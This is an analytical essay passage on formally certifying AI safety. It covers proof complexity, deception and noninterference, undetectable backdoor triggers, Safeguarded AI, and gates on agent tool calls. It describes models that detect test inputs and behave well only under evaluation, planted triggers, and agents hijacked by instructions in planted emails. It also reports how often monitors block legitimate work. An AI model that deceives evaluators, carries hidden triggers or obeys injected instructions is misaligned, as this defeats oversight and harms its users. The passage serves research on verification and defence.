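Deployed language models read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. A model that reads at most 100,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10^500,000 possible full-length inputs. That number is finite, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply. A claim about every prompt and its reply is in coNP, measured against the size of the whole computation. If the model picks tokens at random, the random choices count as part of the input.

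An agent that keeps summarizing and overwriting its context can run indefinitely with the same finite memory, so the relevant complexity class for claims about its whole future is PSPACE. Its memory is still finite if it has a disk and a programming language, but a disk has too many states for a proof to list them all. The theory of unlimited memory is therefore often more useful for understanding what an agent with such general-purpose tools can do.

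### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws the much stronger conclusion from these results that formal certification of alignment over open-ended inputs is impossible. The May version argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the network. A procedure can have any two of these properties.

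The verifier in the paper gets only the AI system, with no certificate despite the title, and must answer "aligned" or "unaligned" by itself. The trilemma is therefore about deciding whether a system is aligned, while certification lets a prover do the search beforehand. The section on neural networks gave a similar limit for certificates, but under the assumption that NP ≠ coNP, which is stronger than Agarwal's assumption that P ≠ NP. That limit matters only to someone who needs every safe network to have a certificate, and under Necula and Lee's scheme a supplier whose program has no certificate can rewrite the program.

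Agarwal's theorem about deciding relies on two results: verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and Turing-complete systems fall under Rice's theorem. Both results are correct, though Agarwal notes that only the NP-hardness applies to language models with fixed context and precision. Agarwal also points to the huge number of regions in which a deep network behaves linearly, but that number doesn't by itself make a proof long. For example, the sum of 30 small functions in the section on neural networks had about a billion cases, yet a single combination of inequalities proved the bound.

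The other theorem has a more serious problem, because it assumes that a tractable verifier learns about a system only by running it on a limited number of inputs. Such a verifier can't distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one that gives the same outputs on those inputs. A verifier that can read the weights doesn't have to treat the two alike, because their weights can still differ.

In Agarwal's own example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal claims that even a verifier with unlimited computing power can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without testing an input between them. But a verifier that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and about as fast as possible.

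Even a verifier without access to θ needs only one test. If the system outputs 1 for the input 0.05, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. The test rejects only one aligned system, the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05. Agarwal's formula for the number of systems a verifier must miss gives a larger gap because it sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its tests. A real verifier would choose its tests for a property that was already specified.

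For the same reason, the two barriers aren't independent, as Agarwal claims. If P = NP, a verifier could read a ReLU network's weights and decide any linear property in polynomial time, no matter how few inputs it tested.

The paper also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Interval bounds proved a property over 49% of the intended region but failed at 64%, which Agarwal takes as confirmation of the theorem about queries. But interval methods use the weights, not just queries, and they fail because their bounds are loose. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact proof would need at most 529 cases. The network may not have had the property, since it was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, and in that case a sound verifier could not have proved it.

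There is still a good argument against treating test results as proof. A benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, only runs the model on selected inputs. Such testing can easily miss a circuit's one harmful input among 2^40. Agarwal also sensibly advises developers to state which guarantee they have given up and which inputs the remaining guarantees cover. But worst-case results don't determine whether a particular system built to be provable has a short proof.

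### What a better prover can shorten

A more capable AI prover can find proofs faster, including ones that people would miss. But it can't make the shortest proof in a fixed proof system any shorter, because that length depends only on the claim and the rules. Haken's lower bound therefore applies however capable the prover is.

According to Cook and Reckhow, if P = NP, some algorithm could take any statement of set theory and any number n, and determine in polynomial time whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Mathematicians would no longer have to search for proofs of reasonable length. But the running time would still grow with n, and if the shortest proof had 2^80 symbols, it would be too long for a prover to produce or a checker to read.

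Recent progress has mostly made proofs faster to find. Anthropic reports that its Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. The result is 13 million lines of Lean code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics it builds on. Much shorter proofs may well exist, and a better prover might find them, but finding a proof quickly doesn't show how short it could be.

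A new lemma can shorten the best known proof, as it did in the example with 30 functions, where 60 cases replaced a billion. If the proof system could already express the lemma, a proof that short existed before anyone found it. Otherwise, someone has to change the system, as Cook and Reckhow did by allowing abbreviations. When many claims share a lemma, a checker can store it once it is proved, as Keel does with its table of identities, and every later certificate can use it without repeating the proof.

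Stronger axioms can shorten proofs by more than any computable amount. Let T be a sound theory that includes arithmetic, and let A be a true statement that T can't prove. If A is added as an axiom, "A or S" has a very short proof for any statement S. Suppose a computable function of that proof's length bounded the length of the shortest proof in T, whenever T has one. A computer could then determine whether T proves "A or S" by checking every proof up to that bound. But T proves "A or S" exactly when S follows from T together with "not A", and no algorithm can decide this for every S, so no such function exists.

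Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski published a speed-up result of this kind in 1971. Krajíček notes that such results give no insight into the corresponding questions for propositional logic, so we learn little from them about circuits or neural networks with finitely many inputs. If NP ≠ coNP, no sound set of axioms gives every tautology a short proof that a checker can verify quickly. There might still be a best proof system, whose proofs are never more than polynomially longer than any other system's, but Krajíček thinks there most likely isn't. In that case, whatever system a checker uses, some stronger system has far shorter proofs for some family of claims. An AI prover could propose that stronger system, but the new system's axioms would become part of the trusted base, and a single false one could let the checker accept an unsafe program.

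## Claims that a system has no harmful side effects, deception or hidden triggers

The results about quantifiers apply to claims already written as formulas. People most want to claim that an advanced AI system has no harmful side effects, doesn't deceive anyone and has no hidden triggers. These claims use words without an agreed formal meaning. Each has a narrower version that can have a compact certificate, but the narrower version leaves out much of what worries people.

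### Side effects and their baselines

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes two years of old log files. A month later the company loses a lawsuit because it no longer has the logs. Losing the lawsuit was a side effect of deleting the files, which was the agent's job.

To say that the agent caused the loss, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is called the baseline. In Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, one suggested specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a world in which the system does nothing. For every situation s and every harm h on some list H, this could be written as

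P(h | s, the agent acts) ≤ P(h | s, the agent does nothing) + ε

The claim covers all situations and all listed harms, and each probability is a sum over all possible futures. It resembles a two-run property, but at most one of the two runs happens, and the other exists only in the world model.

Impact measures score how much an agent changes its surroundings relative to a baseline, and researchers have tried several baselines. If the baseline is the world before the agent started, every later change counts against the agent, even if someone else made it, so an agent trained to keep its score low has a reason to stop people from editing their own files. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that cures a patient can lower its score by making the patient ill again.

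Comparing each action with a pause at the same moment removes that incentive. But for an agent driving a car, a pause means letting go of the wheel. If that would cause a crash with probability 0.9, the formula allows the agent to cause a crash with the same probability. A proof can't show which baseline is right, because the baseline is part of the specification.

The list H is no easier to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about whether some cases count. It also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which for the server agent would include lawsuits.

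### Certifying a footprint

The part that can be certified is a footprint, a limit on what the agent touches directly. Let W be the set of files it may change. For each of the agent's steps, with f the contents of a file before the step and f′ the contents after it, the claim is

f′ = f for every file outside W

This property quantifies over steps and files, and needs no baseline, list of harms or model of the company's legal affairs. If every write passes through one small program that checks whether the file's location is inside W, the certificate only has to cover that program, as with the spending ledger. But on many systems a file name inside W can be a link to a file outside it, which a proof about names alone would miss.

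A footprint limits only the changes an agent makes directly, not their later effects. An agent that may write to a single file has a tiny footprint, but if hospital pumps read their doses from that file, a wrong number could kill someone. Similarly, if the log folder is in W, the agent that deleted the log files stayed within its footprint.

A second certificate could show that no other program reads the files in W, if the rest of the system is ordinary software too. These proofs do not cover the effects of a person reading one of the files and acting on it.

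### What a definition of deception requires

The usual philosophical definition is that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. For a system S, a listener T and a statement φ, this gives four conditions:

- φ is false.
- T believes φ because of what S said.
- S does not believe φ.
- S said it in order to make T believe φ.

"S never deceives" means that for every conversation and every statement φ, at least one of these conditions fails.

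An AI sales assistant might tell a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident, when it has. This is a mistake if the assistant relied on an error in the dealer's database, but deception if it had read the accident report and made the claim to get the sale. The reply is the same in both cases, so a checker that looks only at the reply can't distinguish them.

Checking the first condition requires a world model that includes the car's history, and checking the second requires a model of the buyer. The other two conditions are about the assistant itself. To check intention, we also have to ask the counterfactual question of what the assistant would have said if the statement had no effect on the buyer's beliefs.

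Beliefs are hard to find in a language model's weights. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) recommends the intentional stance, a pragmatic approach that attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. This is often useful for language models. But a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The sales assistant might act as if the car were undamaged in one conversation and damaged in the next.

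On this view, the weights determine how the model behaves in each context, and any belief belongs to a particular context. The weights don't contain a belief about the car that a checker could look up, so a proof would have to cover every context.

Some philosophers hold instead that a belief requires an internal structure that represents the proposition. A certificate could then identify a pattern of activity as meaning "this car has been in an accident". Researchers might find a pattern that fits 10,000 test conversations, but the certificate would have to show that it keeps this meaning in every conversation. That is an interpretability claim about a large model, and the compact proofs of such claims so far are for very small models.

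Dalrymple and colleagues encounter the same problem with a chatbot that must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this rule requires extracting the chatbot's beliefs, though not predicting what the advice will do.

### Noninterference

One kind of deception leaves a trace that a checker can look for without mentioning beliefs. A system that behaves well only while people are testing it must behave differently when they are not. Suppose a flag b is 1 during tests and 0 in normal use, and let M(x, b) be everything the system visibly does on input x. The claim is

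M(x, 0) = M(x, 1) for every x

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this kind of property in 1982 under the name noninterference. They were working on computer security, where secret inputs must not affect what outsiders can see. Here the flag is the secret input. If the system makes random choices, the two runs can use the same random numbers.

Noninterference makes test results more useful, because a system that behaves well on x in a test will also behave well on the same x in normal use. It doesn't show that the system is honest, because a system that tells the same lie with either flag also satisfies it.

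As with global robustness, the prover can combine two copies of M into one program, here with the same x but different flags. The two-run property then becomes an ordinary safety property: the combined program never reaches a state where the two outputs differ. An inductive invariant can prove this.

Suppose a program counts requests in a variable n and computes each reply from the request and n. When b is 1, it also adds a line to a test log. A suitable invariant is that n has the same value in both copies. The logs differ, but the replies don't depend on them. If a programmer makes the program stop replying once the log is full, the invariant no longer guarantees equal replies, and the check fails at that step.

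The method gets harder to apply when the flag changes how many times a loop runs, because the copies reach different stages of the computation and the invariant has to relate those stages.

### Labels instead of two copies

Security types are a cheaper certificate. The programmer labels each variable as clean or tainted, where tainted means that the flag may affect it. The flag itself is tainted, the replies must be clean, and a checker applies these rules:

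- Anything computed from a tainted value is tainted.
- A clean variable can't receive a tainted value.
- If a branch depends on a tainted value, the code inside it can't change a clean variable.

The last rule catches programs that leak the flag without copying it. For example, "if b = 1, reply yes, otherwise reply no" puts only constants into the reply, but the reply reveals the flag. As in typed assembly language, the labels are the whole certificate. But the rules reject some harmless programs, such as one that computes its reply as x + b − b, which always equals x. The method with two copies could prove that program safe. These simple rules also ignore timing, so a program could still reveal the flag by replying more slowly during tests.

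If the flag is an input to a neural network, the labels help little, because almost every neuron soon becomes tainted. The prover then has to analyse two copies of the network, which is feasible only for small networks. But if the surrounding software never passes the flag to the network, the labels can prove noninterference for a network of any size, so a developer could produce such a certificate for a large language model today.

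### When the input reveals the test

That certificate does not rule out a model that behaves differently when tested, because the model may be able to infer from x that it is being tested. Suppose every test email contains an address at example.com and no real email does. A model that behaves well only when an email contains "example.com" still satisfies M(x, 0) = M(x, 1), since it never uses b. The formula compares the model's outputs on the same email under two flags, so it never compares a test email with a real one.

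Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing has trouble ruling out deceptive alignment, in which a system subverts an evaluation by detecting features found only in the test environment. Noninterference doesn't solve this problem unless the test inputs could also occur in use.

Let R(x, x′) mean that x′ is a real-life counterpart of the test input x. A stronger claim would be that M behaves equivalently on x and x′ whenever R(x, x′) holds. R is easy to define if only the addresses differ. But test emails may also be tidier than real ones, or refer to a bank account that never receives any money, and a model could use any such difference as its flag.

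A builder can remove a known clue by putting a filter in front of the model. If the filter replaces every email address with the same placeholder, the builder can use security types to prove that the addresses have no effect on the model. Each proof covers only the clues that somebody thought of. The filter may also make the model less useful, since an unfamiliar address is often the best sign that an email is a scam.

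### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a pattern in the input that switches a system to harmful behaviour. A coding assistant might write secure programs unless the request contains a particular phrase, for example. Let X be a set of requests that the assistant normally handles safely, and write x + t for the request x with the phrase t inserted. We could call t a trigger if x + t leads to harmful code for at least half the requests in X. The claim that there are no triggers is then

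for every t, fewer than half the x in X make x + t harmful

This claim covers every possible phrase and, for each one, involves a count over requests. Running the assistant on a few hundred random requests gives a good estimate of the count for any one phrase. Sampling doesn't help find a planted phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token phrases and a random sample will almost certainly miss the planted one.

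The claim that no input leads to harmful code is stronger, because it rules out isolated failures as well as triggers, but it has the simpler, familiar form "for every x". For both claims, only a bounded version can be certified. For example, a verifier may be able to prove that no change to a small patch of pixels alters a small classifier's answer for a given set of photographs. Another approach leaves the trigger in place and checks each action before it takes effect.

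Under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant triggers that no efficient procedure can detect without prior knowledge of them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this possibility as an extreme case.

The undetectability result concerns people who see only the finished model, so it doesn't rule out a certificate that contains information from an honest trainer. Similarly, cryptographers believe that no efficient procedure can tell whether a suitably chosen large number is the product of two primes or three. But someone who made the number by multiplying two primes can hand them over with a Pratt certificate for each, and anyone can then confirm that there are exactly two.

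If planted triggers can't be detected efficiently from a model's weights, then a certificate that a model has no trigger can't be computed efficiently from the weights alone. A procedure that computed such certificates for clean models would also detect triggers, because a sound checker would reject whatever it produced for a model with a trigger. The certificate would therefore have to include information that is hard to recover from the weights, as two large primes are hard to recover from their product.

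There is no known equivalent of the two primes for a large neural network. A complete record of training would not be enough by itself, because a dishonest trainer could choose the supposedly random starting weights to hide a trigger. An honest trainer may also miss a trigger that somebody else put in the training data, so the certificate has to prove that there is no trigger rather than rely on the trainer's good faith.

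### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues try to make broad claims provable. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. It may produce a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, but the definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation.

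They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the claim covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
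| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The proof certificates discussed so far are at level 9, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider sufficient. A footprint combines a level 3 specification with a level 5 world model, if one trusts the hardware. The claim that a chatbot never causes harm needs a far more ambitious specification and a model of the chatbot's users.

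One proposal for handling human behaviour is for the world model to list the things people might do, without saying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of them happens. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but the list has to be chosen carefully. If it allows a pedestrian to jump in front of a car at any moment, the verifier can't certify any car that moves.

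The framework also accounts for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, then it should do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate ε of 0.1% per step, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To get 99% for 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.001%. Someone has to estimate ε from experience, because the proof doesn't supply it.

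Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. A shorter deployment reduces n, the number of steps. But 100 deployments of 10 steps have the same total risk as one deployment of 1,000 steps, unless someone corrects the world model between deployments.

They argue that a good world model may be easier to build than an explanation of the AI system. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. But chess favours their case because it has a complete set of written rules, unlike a hospital or an economy.

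### Does the proof reach the physical world?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises three objections to plans of this kind in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests whether programs have stated properties. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overclaim.

His first objection is that model weights are intractable to reason about. Even a small model with a few billion parameters is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle, and the small scale of proof-producing verification so far supports him. He adds that a proof which treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the actual model. This is too strong, because a proof can leave a margin larger than the rounding error. The framework also doesn't always require a proof about the weights, because a verifier may check the system's outputs instead.

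The second objection is that a world model only replaces the problem of showing that an AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Other critics add that a proof is about symbols and can't show that the symbols describe the world correctly. Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. The recipient of a proof must also know that it describes the machine they are using. This is especially hard for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, and Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems.

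DNA synthesis has become the standard example. Hatfield-Dodds objects to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that synthesis machines should prove that their output is safe for humans, which he says would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues include two versions of the idea. In one, an AI system verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below some bound, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully. In the other, a machine provably can't synthesize certain pathogens. This could be a claim about software that checks each order against a list, and such a claim could have a short certificate. Biologists would still have to write the list, and the software would approve any dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

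### The reply from engineering

Supporters of verification point out that engineers have never had a proof from physics that a bridge will stand. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers now have design rules, tables of material strengths and a good idea of where these apply. Someone could write the rules in a language such as Lean and include with each design a proof that it follows them.

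Proofs about models can be useful in practice. A certificate for a bridge design covers only the drawing, but the long record of bridges that stayed up is evidence that such drawings predict how real bridges behave.

The engineering record comes from designers who wanted their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a collapse could search through the designs that satisfy every rule for one that fails. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same danger as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that works well in normal conditions can stop working once somebody optimizes for it. Proof certificates are meant for provers that nobody has to trust, and the engineering record offers the least evidence about that case.

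The choice of model can limit a proof even when there is no adversary. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A proof based on the ship's circuit diagram might show that a backup generator always starts when the main supply fails, but the diagram doesn't include the possibility that the generator breaks down. One can add breakdowns to the model, but the proof will then cover only the ones that were added.

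Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to doubts about world models. The first is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them where others can challenge them. This is right, and it is an advantage over an informal argument. The second is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because a planner only needs to predict the results of the plan it has chosen and can avoid situations it doesn't understand, while a verifier has to be right about everything the system might do. The planner's knowledge may also be spread through a network's weights in a form nobody can audit.

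Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to the proposal to use AI to write verified software and deploy that instead. He supports writing such software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks and somebody will use it for them. People can also turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that asks the tool for the best action, sends the answer to a robot and repeats. A proof that the tool's code is correct doesn't prevent them from doing this.

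### Safeguarded AI by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding document, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), predicted that people would eventually build auditable models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. The original programme plan, published in early 2024, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

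Nine teams began work on applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two projects, one of them on learning agents that could coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries to balance the power grid. Grid operators have not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees, so the team set out to write rigorous specifications and test problems for it.

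ARIA has since changed much of the plan. It stopped an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised machine learning for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

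Her May 2026 plan also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and on cybersecurity as the first application. It is due to end in late 2027.

The results ARIA has described are mostly groundwork. One team that it presents as an example of progress works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. These are useful steps towards a world model, but not yet a certificate for a deployed AI system.

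In December 2026 ARIA was still inviting proposals for the cybersecurity work. Funded teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under stated assumptions about attackers. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid and other infrastructure.

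There is good evidence that this can work. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to build world models. Still, the new focus favours claims that are much easier to certify. For example, a firewall's specification can define which packets it lets through, and proving that the firewall meets it doesn't require a model of the people who send them.

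## Shorter certificates from a narrower claim or a simpler system

ARIA's move from physical systems to cybersecurity traded broad claims for provable ones. Engineers make similar trades when they prove a stronger but simpler claim, design the system around its proof, check each action separately, or halt the system just before it breaks a rule. Each method can produce a short certificate where none was available, but the checker usually refuses something harmless as a result.

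### A stronger claim that is easier to check

If Q implies P, a certificate for Q also certifies P. A builder who wants to show that a program never leaks private data can instead prove that it never opens a network connection, as in the earlier example of the coding agent. This substitution rules out some safe programs, such as a weather app that sends only the name of a city. The proof also isn't enough if data can leave by another route, such as a file that another program uploads.

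Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* discusses a less restrictive rule, which forbids a program to send messages after it reads a file. Two runs that differ only in what the files contain are identical until the first read, and neither sends anything afterward, so outsiders receive the same messages in both. A rule about single runs therefore guarantees a property of pairs of runs. The weather app passes if it fetches the forecast before it opens any file, but not if it reads its own settings first.

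In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a cautious rule of this kind blocks legitimate work. Tether is a monitor from Google DeepMind for AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It can observe which files a command reads and writes, but not what the command does with their contents. If a script reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether assumes that b.txt now contains data from a.txt. Tether refused 74 of 1,590 recorded runs of legitimate work. In 17 of those 74, or about 1% of all the legitimate runs, the agent had opened secret or sensitive files, for example by searching the whole disk for a phrase, and Tether blocked what it did next.

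Other substitutions are far more disruptive. Tether can't follow data through a database or a program running in the background, so its safest rule is to block all such activity or ask the user. Sistla and colleagues report that this rule would affect 36.3% of runs in one of their two benchmarks and 71.5% in the other.

### Designing the system around its proof

A builder can also keep the claim and change the system, for instance by using a typed language, sending all file access through one small program, or building from verified components. Once somebody has verified a component, others can use its theorem without looking inside the component.

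The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished verifying in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof that this code meets its specification is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. The team planned the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided parts of C that are hard to reason about, such as calls through function pointers. They also kept the kernel small by leaving device drivers and file systems outside it, so the proof doesn't cover them.

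CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, took about three person-years to reach 42,000 lines of definitions and proofs. It guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, which would remove the compiler from the trusted base of a program such as Keel. It accepts a large subset of C, and the programs it compiles often run about as fast as those compiled by an old version of GCC with only basic optimisation.

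AI systems have made this kind of work much easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs meet them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write it. The comparison is rough, because well over half of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages. Bursuc and colleagues also found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, so some of the successes may be trivial.

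A year later, few tasks in the older benchmarks remained unsolved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on parts of the same proof. It proved or disproved the statement in each of the 189 tasks in VERINA, one of the collections that Bursuc and colleagues had drawn on.

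Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test from ordinary code. They had an AI agent write solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, translated them into Lean, and generated statements about the translations. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. Real code is harder to verify because numbers can overflow and list positions can be out of range, and the proof has to rule out every such failure. The process deliberately generates some false statements, so an unproved statement isn't always a failure of the prover. The test still used only simple programs, without hash tables or stored state.

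Larger projects are even harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all, and gave agents 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unfinished projects mostly lacked a few shared invariants that many of the remaining specifications depended on.

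Vero also reports five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one of its own. Across these cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to verify the original code. The new programs were correct but less efficient.

Being free to redesign the code doesn't always help. Ye and colleagues compared each agent's results on each project with and without the original code. In 13 cases the agent finished only when it wrote its own code, and in 17 only when it received the original. Agents usually chose an implementation early and then kept working on the proof, even when changing the code might have made the proof easier.

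### A proof for each action

Nobody knows how to design a large language model around a proof. But when a model acts through tools, a certificate can cover one tool call at a time, without any reference to the model.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, work through the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock stands between the agent and its tools. A booking goes through it as follows:

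1. The agent asks to book Hotel Aurora for the first night at a cost of up to €900, and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof has to establish. It uses the contract, a model of what the booking tool can do, and the information that the agent can see.
3. The proof considers each reply that the booking tool could give. In every case spending is at most €900, no passport data has gone anywhere, and Aurora's recorded rating is 8.
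4. The proof checker accepts, and the Airlock makes the booking and records the €900.

The Airlock writes the statement itself, for the same reason that Necula and Lee's kernel computes its own verification condition. Write C(s) for "state s satisfies the contract" and D(s, s′) for "s′ can occur during this call if it starts in s". The proof must cover every state s in which the contract is running, C(s) holds and the agent would see what it sees now. For each one, it has to establish two things:

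D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′

D(s, s′) → C(s′) for every s′

The second formula is the step condition for an inductive invariant, restricted to one call. The first ensures that the model of the tool allows at least one outcome for that call. Without this check, a model that allowed no outcome would make the second formula automatically true, and the Airlock would run the call with no evidence about its effects.

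The agent in the example is dishonest. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, and when the agent requests one, it gets a 5. The statement to prove is then false, so no proof can pass. Later, the agent tries to send the passport to a stranger, following instructions in a planted email. This call also fails, although the Airlock detects neither the commission nor the trick.

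This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed set of permissions would. The contract needs no limit on single payments, because the agent can divide the €2,000 as it likes and prove each time that the total stays within that amount. After the €900 booking, it could not justify another for €1,200, because the total would be €2,100. However, the agent must find a proof for every call, and the proof must also allow for changes that may happen while the Airlock is checking it.

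Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, if the models of the tools are accurate. But a hotel's "rating" in this contract is a score from an AI model that both parties chose in advance. If that model gives a terrible hotel an 8, the agent can book it without breaking the contract.

### How well gates work in tests

Many systems use a simpler gate that checks each tool call against a formal policy itself, without needing a proof from the agent. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into such gates. It reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to hijack an agent. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 44% to 71% of the banking and Slack tests, depending on the agent's model. With the gates, no malicious call ran in either group. In the travel tests, malicious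 calls still ran in 0.7% of cases with one model and 1.4% with the other.

Some harmful actions got through because no rule forbade them. One agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address mentioned in the user's request, which the written policy allowed. In the banking tests, attackers diverted payments to people the user had paid before. A proof that the gate enforces its policy would still be valid in all these cases.

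Gates on tool calls also can't stop an agent from giving bad advice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 69 successful attacks in 4,745 runs under one policy. In 46 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its answer, so there was no call to block. The other 23 were attempts that the benchmark counted as successes based on the conversation.

Another policy in the same paper checks where the details of each call come from. In one test, the user asks for a hotel in Paris from 1 to 5 May, and the planted instruction is to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris for those dates. The dates are the ones the user gave, and the policy has no rule about price, so it can't distinguish the attack from the request.

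*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind. Suppose an action is right in one situation and harmful in another, and the two situations look identical to the policy that decides whether to allow it. A policy that allows the action with probability p lets the attack through with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The only remedy is to observe something that differs between the situations, such as the price of the hotel.

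There is less evidence about lost work. In small trials of *Agenra* (2026), another gate with a verified core, agents completed all five deliveries when nobody attacked them, with or without the gate. Under attack, they completed fewer tasks, again with or without it.

### What a monitor that halts can enforce

A run-time monitor checks a program step by step and halts it just before a forbidden step. In 2000, Schneider worked out which rules such monitors can enforce. A monitor observes only one run, so whether that run satisfies the rule can't depend on other runs. It can't observe future steps, and the program may stop at any moment, so the steps allowed so far must already satisfy the rule. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

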